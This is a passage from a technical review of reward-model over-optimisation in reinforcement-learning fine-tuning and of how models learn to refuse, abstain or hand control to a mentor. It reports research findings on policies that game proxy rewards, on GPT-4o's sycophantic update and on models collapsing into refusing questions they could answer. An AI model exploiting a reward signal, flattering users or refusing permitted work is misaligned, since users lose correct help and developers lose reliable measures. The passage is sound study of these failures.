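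Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. One over-optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the initial policy, which best-of-N would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to reach. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, this policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and continued in the same style. Its other summaries reused many of the same phrases.

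The paper plots the labellers' preferences but doesn't list the values, so in the text it reports only a fall from the peak. The samples leave little doubt that this policy was also worse than its starting point, since the project's supervised models wrote ordinary English. Stiennon and colleagues note that the bad summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

In the same project, training against a later reward model worked. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. With the earlier reward model, halving the penalty strength β from 0.10 to 0.05 let the policy move much further, raising the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.

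### Gold and proxy reward models

Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised an initial policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on demonstrations, against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-N.

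In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-N: d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages zero, so a negative gold score means a policy is worse than it was at the start. In the main text, they describe the fall in gold score but don't say whether any run went below zero.

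The formulas imply where the gold score would return to its starting value of zero. For best-of-N, this happens at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and for reinforcement learning, at about 7.4 times. These ratios hold whatever the values of a and b. The longest best-of-N run drew 60,000 answers, for a KL divergence of about 10. By the formula, its gold score would have returned to zero only if it had peaked by about best-of-32.

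If the formulas hold at that distance, a developer can therefore train well past the best policy before the result is worse than the initial policy. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating the formulas, especially to models capable of manipulating the reward model. A fallback better than the initial policy leaves less room, because the declining gold score would reach the fallback's score sooner.

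A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. Its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so starting from a better policy didn't delay over-optimisation much. Adding a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping training early would have, but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The researchers suspect that this result is sensitive to training settings.

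Later work has done more to extend the experimental design than to test whether models fall below their starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score. A correction for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

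Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model, and either selected answers by best-of-N or reweighted them to approximate the KL optimum. The peak gain in gold score over the initial policy grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. At that rate, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the peak gain by only about 40%.

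These gains are evidence that optimising an imperfect reward model can improve on the initial policy. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to choose how many answers to draw, and reported the best result. A developer without a gold score might draw too many. We also can't tell from the best result whether drawing more answers eventually did worse than the initial policy, because a procedure that can choose N = 1 can always return that policy. The experiments involved no policy training and no human ratings.

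### True reward before and after training

The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* compare each trained policy with its base policy directly. Three of the four main settings are simulations in which a policy makes many decisions in sequence:

- **Traffic:** The learned policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway. True reward depends on commute times, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
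- **Pandemic:** The policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. True reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The base policy imitates a conventional controller.

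The fourth setting is language-model fine-tuning, based on the gold-model design of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023). The base policy is a supervised model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy reward model has 70 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. All policies were trained with PPO for 250 to 500 rounds.

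The table gives median true reward over five runs. For the penalised policies, it shows the type and strength of penalty that did best.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on choices | Penalty on situations reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
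| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent |

Without a penalty, the median policy finished below its base policy in all four settings and in a small grid world about watering tomatoes. In the glucose setting, the base policy is a natural fallback because it resembles a controller that a doctor could use. The trained policy's score there was about eight times as bad as the base policy's.

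These results show that a model can end below its starting point, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the simulations' training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. In the language-model setting, the proxy was less than a hundredth the size of the reward model used as the judge. A developer with a larger reward model and a shorter training run might see no drop below the starting point.

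Penalties prevented most of the damage. In the traffic and language-model settings, penalising differences between the fine-tuned policy's choices and the base policy's was enough to beat the base policy. In the glucose and pandemic settings, the same penalty did little more than return the policy to its starting level. Beating the base policy there required penalising differences in the situations the policies reach, such as a patient's glucose levels. This agrees with the paper's theorem that penalties on choices alone can't guarantee an improvement over many steps. When a model gives a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

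The penalised results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer usually can't see. The results depend heavily on that choice. In the language-model setting, the median policy beat the base policy at only two of nine KL penalty strengths and five of nine chi-squared strengths. The weakest penalties left policies about as bad as having no penalty, while the strongest left them slightly below the base policy, by at most 0.24 points, which might be noise.

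The change from safe to harmful can also be abrupt. In the traffic setting, a KL penalty on choices of strength 0.00025 gave a median of −1.33, better than the base policy's −2.28. At 0.0001, the median was −45.72, about 20 times as bad as the base policy. Someone who weakened a working penalty to seek a little more improvement could have gone from the first result to the second in one step.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

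The GPT-4o update is the best-known case from a deployed product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gives no score for the model before or after the update, so this is not a measured case in the same sense. The post describes how a model can pass its developer's tests before the developer withdraws it.

OpenAI knew that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, one of which was the new signal from users' ratings. It also knew that no pre-launch evaluation specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI launched the model despite the expert testers' doubts because the other results were positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

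OpenAI was less certain about the cause. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI could have tested that explanation by repeating the training without the new signal and comparing the two models, but the account reports no such experiment.

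The return to the previous version is therefore better evidence that the update was worse than its fallback than that reward error was responsible.

### When the measure of true reward is itself wrong

Except for the summarisation study, the language model experiments above use another model's score in place of true reward. That model also makes errors, so a fall in its score might not mean a fall in quality.

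As with learned reward, the change in true value equals the change in gold score minus the change in the gold model's average error. If the gold score falls while true value stays the same, the gold model must underrate the trained policy's answers relative to the initial policy's. This could happen if training produced an unfamiliar but harmless style. In the language-model setting of *Correlated Proxies*, this underrating would have to account for a drop of about 7 points if true value stayed the same.

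The opposite mistake seems more likely, because training pushes the policy towards answers that the proxy overrates, and the gold model may overrate some of them too. In Gao and colleagues' design, the proxy learns only from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to do the same. Training then makes answers longer, which raises the gold score even if the answers are no better. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since their design leaves out every mismatch between the labels and what people want. A fall in gold score is therefore fairly good evidence of harm, while a rise is weaker evidence of improvement.

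Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that training could exploit errors in their stand-in. They didn't train a language model directly on the 8-billion-parameter reward model because, with enough optimisation, the policy could exploit that model too.

The paper also reports conflicting results from two measures, the larger reward model's scores and GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of each run's answers with the base policy's. At the best KL strength, the five runs had a median reward-model score of 16.81 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have scored below about 16.0, and all were close to or above the base policy's 16.37. But one run won only 12% of the GPT-4o-mini comparisons, and the paper describes it as reward hacking. Assuming that both measures cover the same five runs, at least one of them was badly wrong about that policy. With the best chi-squared penalty, both measures showed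 improvement over the base policy, with GPT-4o-mini win rates between 52% and 54%.

Replacing the reward model with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and its preferences about language. If a developer trains with one judge and tests with a similar one, the second judge may approve the answers that exploit those blind spots.

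Checking a proxy metric against human judgments before training isn't enough either. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A developer therefore needs to repeat the check on the trained policy's outputs.

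Human ratings don't depend on another model, but they have errors of their own. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and labellers agreed with researchers on 77%. Collecting more ratings averages out random disagreement but doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers closely because labellers on an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor.

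The trained models wrote longer summaries, which may have biased labellers in their favour. Adjusting for length reduced labellers' preference for them by about 5 percentage points, but the larger trained model still beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time. Length therefore explains some, but not most, of the measured gain.

Labellers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases with especially large differences. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The labellers' judgements were mostly reasonable, and the reference summaries were poor. A policy that beats such a reference may still be worse than the initial policy, so the initial policy's answers need rating too.

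Human ratings answer the objection better when raters can see the fault. The garbled summaries from the over-optimised policy are easy to reject, even without a careful rating procedure. With GPT-4o, users' approval was part of the reward, and the trial before launch also relied on whether users liked the model, so flattery could raise both the reward and the trial results. The medicines example is harder still, because a person without medical training may prefer the confident wrong answer for the same reason that the reward model scores it highly. Only someone who knows or checks the correct answer can show that training made the model worse.

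## When the model can choose the fallback itself

Refusing, abstaining and handing over to a person are answers that a policy can give, so training can make them more or less common like any other answer. Suppose the fallback has learned reward c, the policy chooses it with probability a, and the policy's other answers, its attempts, have an average learned reward of m. The policy's learned value is ac + (1 − a)m, so the fallback's advantage is

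c − V̂(π) = (1 − a)(c − m).

Policy gradient raises the fallback's logit only when c is above the policy's current average reward or, equivalently, above the average reward for its attempts. If a single logit decides between falling back and attempting, the probability of falling back moves in the same direction as that logit.

A policy whose average reward is below c scores worse than one that always falls back. So if the learned rewards are right, policy gradient favours the fallback exactly when the policy does worse than the fallback. In the medicines example the learned rewards are wrong, and training makes refusals less likely from the first step. To reverse this when p = 0.01, a refusal would have to score above 0.545, which is more than the good answer scores. Even then the policy would never settle on the good answer, because the bad one scores higher.

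Many tasks have a clear right answer, so a success can score 1, an error 0 and the fallback a value c in between. The average score for attempts is then the share that succeed, so the best policy falls back whenever its chance of success is below c. Some papers give 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Shifting and rescaling those rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives c = λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 corresponds to c = 0.5 and a penalty of 4.5 to about 0.82.

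With an ordinary KL penalty, the fallback also needs a nonzero initial probability. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an abstain token that the initial policy never produces, so an ordinary penalty would become infinite if the model started using it. The method therefore calculates the penalty only over the other tokens. This lets the model learn to abstain, but the penalty no longer directly limits how often it does so.

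### A fixed fallback reward

A fixed c represents the fallback's value and also determines which way training first moves. A c that represents this value accurately can still start training in the wrong direction.

If the fallback's reward c starts below the policy's average reward on a prompt, it stays below, because training on exact gradients never lowers that average. If c starts above the average, the fallback becomes more common and successes become rarer, leaving fewer successes to learn from. Policy gradient then stalls on the fallback, a common answer with a middling reward. Prompts also affect one another through shared parameters. While most attempts fail, training with a c that is reasonable for hard prompts can lead the policy to choose the fallback on easy prompts too. The same c can lead it to attempt the hard prompts once most attempts succeed.

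Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show both failures in a maze. An agent must reach a goal within 50 steps, or it can take an always-clear passage to a safe square, which counts as the fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. The policy is a small neural network, trained beforehand on a mixture of routes to the goal and to the safe square. With RLOO, the result depended on the fallback reward:

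- **0.1:** the fallback disappeared, and the agent kept trying for the goal with a high error rate.
- **0.2:** the agent still reached the goal sometimes, but progress soon levelled off and the fallback remained the most common outcome.
- **0.3 and every higher value tested:** the agent quickly learned to choose only the fallback.

The middle value was close to the agent's initial success rate, which roughly fits the condition above. GRPO, a widely used method that also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in its group, collapsed to the fallback at 0.4 as well. A bonus for keeping the policy spread out didn't help, and the strongest bonus tested made RLOO collapse to constant errors instead.

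A policy that always falls back is no worse than its fallback, and it may earn more reward than it did before fine-tuning. But it does none of the other things the model could have learned to do. When c is too low, the policy stops using the fallback and can end up worse than it.

### Fallback rewards that adapt

One possible remedy is to adjust c as the policy improves. Arora and colleagues tried setting it to a fraction α of the policy's current success rate. This produced useful policies in the maze, but in mathematics the models almost entirely stopped choosing the fallback. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was abstaining less than 0.5% of the time by about step 260. A 4-billion-parameter model first learned to abstain about 30% of the time, then abruptly stopped around step 850 and finished with an error rate of about 57%.

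The rule may be part of the reason. Every fallback counts as a non-success in the overall success rate, so that rate can't exceed the success rate among attempts. With α no greater than 1, the fallback therefore never has a positive advantage on a prompt of average difficulty. It can gain only on harder prompts, and shared parameters may cancel that gain.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The method samples several answers, finds the share p̂ of attempts that are correct, and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p̂. The paper presents this as an improvement on a fixed reward of 0, which favors abstaining when the chance of success is below 50%. But attempts average 2p̂ − 1, so the new reward also favors abstaining only when p̂ is below 50%. It doubles the difference between the reward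 for abstaining and the average reward for attempting, without moving the threshold.

Using this reward directly lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. On hard questions, the reward raises the group's average score, which shrinks the advantage of the rare correct answers. The final method therefore adjusts only the advantages of abstentions. It abstained more accurately than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, which is weak evidence of an improvement because it comes from a single training run.

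### Changing the objective instead

Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, keeps c fixed but stops maximising the average reward. Writing P_S and P_E for the probabilities of success and error on a prompt, it maximises

(1 − c) ln P_S + c ln(1 − P_E).

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the objective heavily penalizes a policy that nearly always falls back. The paper proves that the ordinary policy gradient shrinks to zero as any one outcome approaches certainty, while the gradient of this objective doesn't shrink near constant fallback or constant error. The proof assumes that the logits' gradients are bounded and that some change to the parameters can still make better outcomes more likely. It covers only exact gradients and doesn't guarantee that the final policy beats the fallback.

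With sampled answers, the successes in a batch share a total weight of 1 − c, however few there are, and all the non-errors share a weight of c. In a batch of 32 with one success, 30 fallbacks and one error, at c = 0.4, the ordinary objective gives the success an advantage of 0.59 and the error −0.41. GracefulRL gives them 0.58 and −0.03, so the success counts far more than the error. But a batch of 32 fallbacks produces no update under either method, so GracefulRL can still get stuck if successes become too rare to sample. In the maze at c = 0.8, it collapsed to the fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update and kept some success with 64.

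For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained one model on five values of c at once, adding a sentence to each prompt to indicate how cautious to be. At c = 0.8 the sentence was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 79.1% with the boldest prompt to 8.9% with the most cautious one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

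The third setting was Minesweeper, where a model reveals cells one at a time and loses if it hits a mine. Surviving to the turn limit without clearing the board counts as the fallback. Compared with training on success alone, training with c = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17% to 6%. The paper suggests that learning to stay safe kept the model in positions from which it could still win. A model trained with RLOO at c = 0.5, however, always took the fallback.

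These results show a much better trade between success and error, but the paper doesn't compare the trained policies with always falling back. A policy wins that comparison when the success rate among its attempts is higher than c. The published rates are enough to check several cases:

| GracefulRL model | c, the score for always falling back | Success | Error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
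| 1.7B, training problems | 0.40 | 21% | 21% | 0.44 |
| 4B, AIME | 0.80 | at most 17.8% | 8.9% | at most 0.76 |
| 4B, Minesweeper | 0.50 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 0.86 |
| 4B, Minesweeper | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 0.89 |

On AIME, the most cautious model did slightly worse than a model that never answered, if abstaining is truly worth c = 0.8. At most about two thirds of its attempts were right, and it needed 80% to match abstaining. It would beat abstaining if abstaining were worth 0.6. AIME wasn't the training set, so the model may have been too confident on unfamiliar problems, but the objective could also produce this result.

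Suppose a model's attempts at some prompt succeed with a fixed probability q below c. Never attempting the prompt then gives the highest average reward, but GracefulRL's objective is highest when the model attempts it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) and so errs with probability 1 − c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the model attempts the prompt about 22% of the time, and its average reward is 0.16 lower than the fallback's. The logarithm that prevents collapse to the fallback can therefore leave the policy worse than the fallback on hard prompts. In practice the algorithm produces fewer errors than the objective's optimum implies, because the first term drops out of the update whenever none of the sampled answers succeeds.

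The model's caution carried over to other subjects on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from many fields. Its F1 score for abstaining, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. A standard instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.59. The researchers haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

### When one attempt can be arbitrarily bad

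In all these experiments an error has a fixed penalty, so a policy can make mistakes, learn from them and recover. Liaw and Plaut (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round their learner sees an input and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner observes a noisy version of the true reward only when it commits.

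A learner would have no hope of avoiding disaster without some link between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Liaw and Plaut assume that the existing policy does well on one fully familiar input, and that its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. They also assume that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Even under these assumptions, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. If every input is very far from the familiar one, no learner can make its average regret per round approach zero, because it has no safe way to find out whether committing is good.

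The algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds. Inside the ball, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. For any fixed distribution, average regret per round approaches zero as T grows, so any shortfall in the learner's average reward compared with always abstaining also approaches zero.

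The guarantee covers only average regret, so the algorithm may still incur large single losses while it learns. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the ball has a radius of about 14, and single losses may be about that large. Learning is also very slow when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring logarithms, average regret after T rounds in n dimensions shrinks like T^(−1/(n+2)), so with ten dimensions a tenfold reduction takes a trillion times as many rounds. The algorithm must also be given L and the amount of noise in advance. A language model's prompts have no obvious distance measure that would satisfy the smoothness assumption, since changing one word in a question about medicines can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one.

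### Handing over when predicted value drops

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the choice of fallback separate from the reward. Their agent acts over many steps and has one or more mentors, who may be people or trusted AI policies. It considers every computable model of its environment, gives simpler models more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest predicted value. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, a large negative number. An agent used to high rewards can therefore gain little from a novel plan, while its models allow for a much larger loss.

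A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. If the agent assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to receiving −L forever, its predicted value can't be above −1. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough for a mentor to take over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so the agent can learn from their actions.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results. First, the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at all but a shrinking share of time steps. This comparison starts from the agent's present situation at each step, so it doesn't count damage the agent has already done. The second result covers such damage. If L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy is never the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. So if such an event is a catastrophe that no mentor would cause, the agent won't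 cause it either.

The second result requires L to double with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The proven limit on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. With L = 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and an initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true environment, that limit is about 7 million steps. Protecting against more complicated catastrophes may therefore mean relying on mentors for much longer.

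The agent can't be built as described, because no computer can calculate its predictions. It is also cautious about harmless novelty, so it may never achieve things that its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might create a successor without the same restriction. But its design carries over to real systems. A rule outside the optimising policy determines when the handover happens, so training can't remove the handover by giving it a low score.

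### Prompts on which the fallback does harm

Suppose refusing is worth 0 on 95% of medical prompts and −2 on the 5% where someone needs urgent help, for an average of −0.1. A developer who scores every refusal at −0.1 overrates refusing by 1.9 on the urgent prompts. If the model's attempts at those prompts average −0.5, it should attempt them. But it will learn to refuse because −0.1 is higher than −0.5, losing 1.5 each time. Comparing the trained policy with always refusing won't reveal this loss, because both refuse the urgent prompts.

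This case also violates Liaw and Plaut's assumption that abstaining is always safe. Their algorithm stops committing once it is confident that the reward for committing is below 0, so it would refuse the urgent prompts indefinitely. If refusing could do unlimited harm, the learner would have no safe action. Ebtekar and Cohen's mentors can respond to each situation differently, which helps if they respond well.

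Even when refusing carries the same penalty on every prompt, a model can learn to refuse the wrong prompts. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each prompt had its own logit for answering or abstaining, policy gradient with a weak KL penalty would settle on nearly the right decision for each. But if prompts share parameters and answering everything is worse on average than refusing everything, the model can drift towards refusing everything. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because as answering becomes rare, the penalty's gradient towards the initial policy shrinks by the same factor as the reward gradient.

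They tested this on factual questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On 500 held-out questions that it usually answered correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward updates from the questions it usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1.000. The updates from hard questions had therefore caused the model to refuse easy ones. In a single run with a larger model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, then partly recovered after more than 6,000. None of these experiments makes refusing worse on some prompts than on others, so the harm in the urgent case remains unmeasured.

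As a remedy, Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report its confidence. It abstains only after deployment, when its confidence is below a threshold. The developer can then choose a lower threshold for urgent prompts without retraining. In Arora and colleagues' mathematics tests, a similar method did worse than GracefulRL, and its accuracy on AIME began to fall while its confidence reports were still improving. But that method gave accuracy and calibrated confidence equal weight. Che and colleagues prove that accuracy needs the larger weight, and they gave it twice as much, so the comparison doesn't test their version.

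### Refusals with the wrong score

If the reward model overrates refusals and scores everything else correctly, the policy refuses too often and loses useful answers. But any policy that scores higher than always refusing is still better than always refusing. Underrating refusals is more dangerous. If refusing is worth 0.5 but scores 0.3, training favours attempts that succeed 40% of the time, even though each is worth 0.1 less than a refusal.

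Training on correctness alone is an extreme case because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, which is below average whenever some attempts succeed. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard training of this kind could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%, leaving models to give confident answers to unanswerable mathematics problems. Making 10% of the training data unanswerable problems largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward. These questions are the easier case because refusing is always right. The same paper found that models avoided errors by putting less information in their answers. A reward for accuracy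 alone may overrate this kind of partial refusal.

These studies concern rewards based on checking answers. A reward model trained on human preferences may misjudge refusals in either direction.

The training algorithm can also distort a correct score. Suppose a GRPO group of G answers contains one attempt and G − 1 abstentions worth 0. Dividing by the spread of scores gives the attempt an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. Che and colleagues show that when attempts are this rare, a penalty of 4.5 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. An attempt with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.65 on average under the intended rule, yet training makes it more common. The intended penalty takes effect again as attempts become more common, so on such questions the policy settles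 at roughly one attempt per group.

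## Training methods that protect the fallback's value

KL penalties and fixed rewards for abstaining leave the reward model's scores unchanged and limit how training can use them. Because several different reward functions fit the evidence, a developer can instead train a policy that does at least as well as the fallback under all of them.

### The worst-case gain over the fallback

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, developed this idea for organisations, such as hospitals, that have a working strategy and limited data from using it. They call a new policy safe if its true performance is sure to be no worse than the current strategy's. They assume that the organisation knows the rewards but can only estimate, within a known margin of error, how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. In reward-model fine-tuning,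 by contrast, the developer can see which answer the model gave but is unsure how good it is. Petrik and colleagues say their method extends easily to estimated rewards, but they omit the details.

For single answers, the extension takes a few lines. Let R be the set of rewards the developer considers plausible, and write V_r(π) for the value of policy π if r were the true reward. The developer chooses the policy that maximises

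min over r in R of [V_r(π) − V_r(π_F)],

which is the policy's gain over the fallback under the least favourable plausible reward. The fallback's gain over itself is zero under every reward, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least zero. If the true reward is in R, the true gain can't be lower than the worst-case gain, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the fallback.

In the medicines example, suppose the developer knows that a refusal is worth 0 and the good answer 0.5, but knows only that the bad answer is worth between −1 and 1. A policy's worst-case gain over always refusing is then 0.5 times the probability of the good answer, minus the probability of the bad one. Always giving the good answer maximises this worst-case gain. The table also shows three variations.

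| Plausible rewards | Fallback | Chosen policy | Worst-case gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer from −1 to 1 | Always refusing | Good answer always | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bad answer from −1 to 1 | Initial policy, p = 0.01 | Good answer 99%, bad answer 1% | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Bad answer from −1 to 1, good answer from −0.2 to 0.6 | Always refusing | Always refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Bad answer from 0.6 to 1 | Always refusing | Bad answer always | 0.60 | −1.00 |

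In the second row, the chosen policy gives the bad answer exactly 1% of the time, as the fallback does. Giving it less often would lose value if it were really worth 1, and giving it more often would lose value if it were worth −1. The policy is still worth 0.485, compared with at most 0.053 for any KL penalty with the same starting point, and the entire difference comes from knowing which score to distrust.

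In the last row, the true reward lies outside the set, and the guarantee fails completely. A wider set makes that mistake less likely but allows less improvement. Once the good answer might be slightly harmful, as in the third row, the developer can guarantee nothing better than refusing. In general, the chosen policy's true gain is at least as large as any other policy's worst-case gain. Improvement therefore depends on having good data about better policies, but safety does not.

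The developer doesn't need to know how good the fallback is, because each comparison applies the same reward to both policies. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with the usual test, which compares the new policy's worst case with the fallback's best case. In one of their examples, the new policy earns 11 against the fallback's 10 under one model of the world, and −9 against −10 under another. It is one point better under both models, but the usual test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The test would also reject the fallback itself, because its worst case is −10 and its best is 10.

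The developer also has to find the worst case correctly. In Petrik and colleagues' setting, this is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently) even for a fixed policy, because an error about one step affects many later ones. With single answers, the gain is a weighted sum of rewards, so the difficulty is in searching the set of plausible rewards. For a language model, these rewards are the outputs of large neural networks, and a search that misses the worst of them will overstate the guaranteed gain. Failing to find the best policy matters less, since any policy with a worst-case gain of at least zero is safe.

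A policy that gains on average can still do harm on some prompts. If the rewards on different prompts are unrelated, and the policy can choose its answers to each prompt independently, the best policy has a worst-case gain of at least zero on every prompt. A language model can't choose its answers independently because its prompts share parameters, so a gain on common prompts may offset a loss on rare ones.

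Petrik and colleagues tested an approximate version that treats the baseline's effects as exactly known. In a simulation of customers using a website, a policy trained as though the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The approximate method improved on the baseline by following it wherever the model was unreliable and departing from it elsewhere. In a simulation of a company trading stored energy, it also gave the best results in most cases.

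### Why a fitted reward needs a margin

A developer who doesn't know which scores to distrust can look at how many comparisons support each one. Suppose annotators have compared refusals with good answers thousands of times, but compared the bad answer with a refusal only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the annotator preferred the bad answer. In that case the best-fitting reward gives the bad answer the highest score allowed, 1, and a policy that follows this reward greedily always gives the bad answer. The bad answer is 1.5 worse than the good one, so the expected loss is about 0.40, and more comparisons between refusals and good answers wouldn't reduce it.

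Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem with four answers and prove that the greedy policy is on average at least 0.1 worse than the best policy, however many comparisons there are. On the same problem, a pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

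They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Write θ̂ for the fitted weights and m(π) for the average features of the answers that π gives. The pessimistic value of π is

θ̂·(m(π) − v) − f ‖m(π) − v‖,

where v is a reference vector chosen in advance. The size ‖m(π) − v‖ is large when the policy differs from v in ways that the comparisons rarely tested. The margin f shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This formula gives the policy's lowest value, relative to v, over all weights that fit the comparisons to within the margin.

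If v is the fallback's average feature vector, the pessimistic value is a policy's worst-case gain over the fallback, and the fallback scores zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data instead, but their theorem holds for any v. By that theorem, with high probability, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy π by at most a constant times f ‖m(π) − v‖. This bound is zero when π is the fallback and v is its feature vector. When π is a better policy, the bound depends on how well the comparisons cover the difference between π and the fallback.

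This protects against having too few comparisons, but not against a mistake that annotators share. Collecting more of their judgements would only narrow the margin around the wrong score and leave the true reward outside the set, as in the last row of the table.

The formula also assumes fixed features. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can't apply it directly when the whole reward model is a neural network. The researchers see the usual penalty for diverging from the initial policy as a rough substitute. Later methods approximate the margin in other ways.

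### A supervised loss that acts as pessimism

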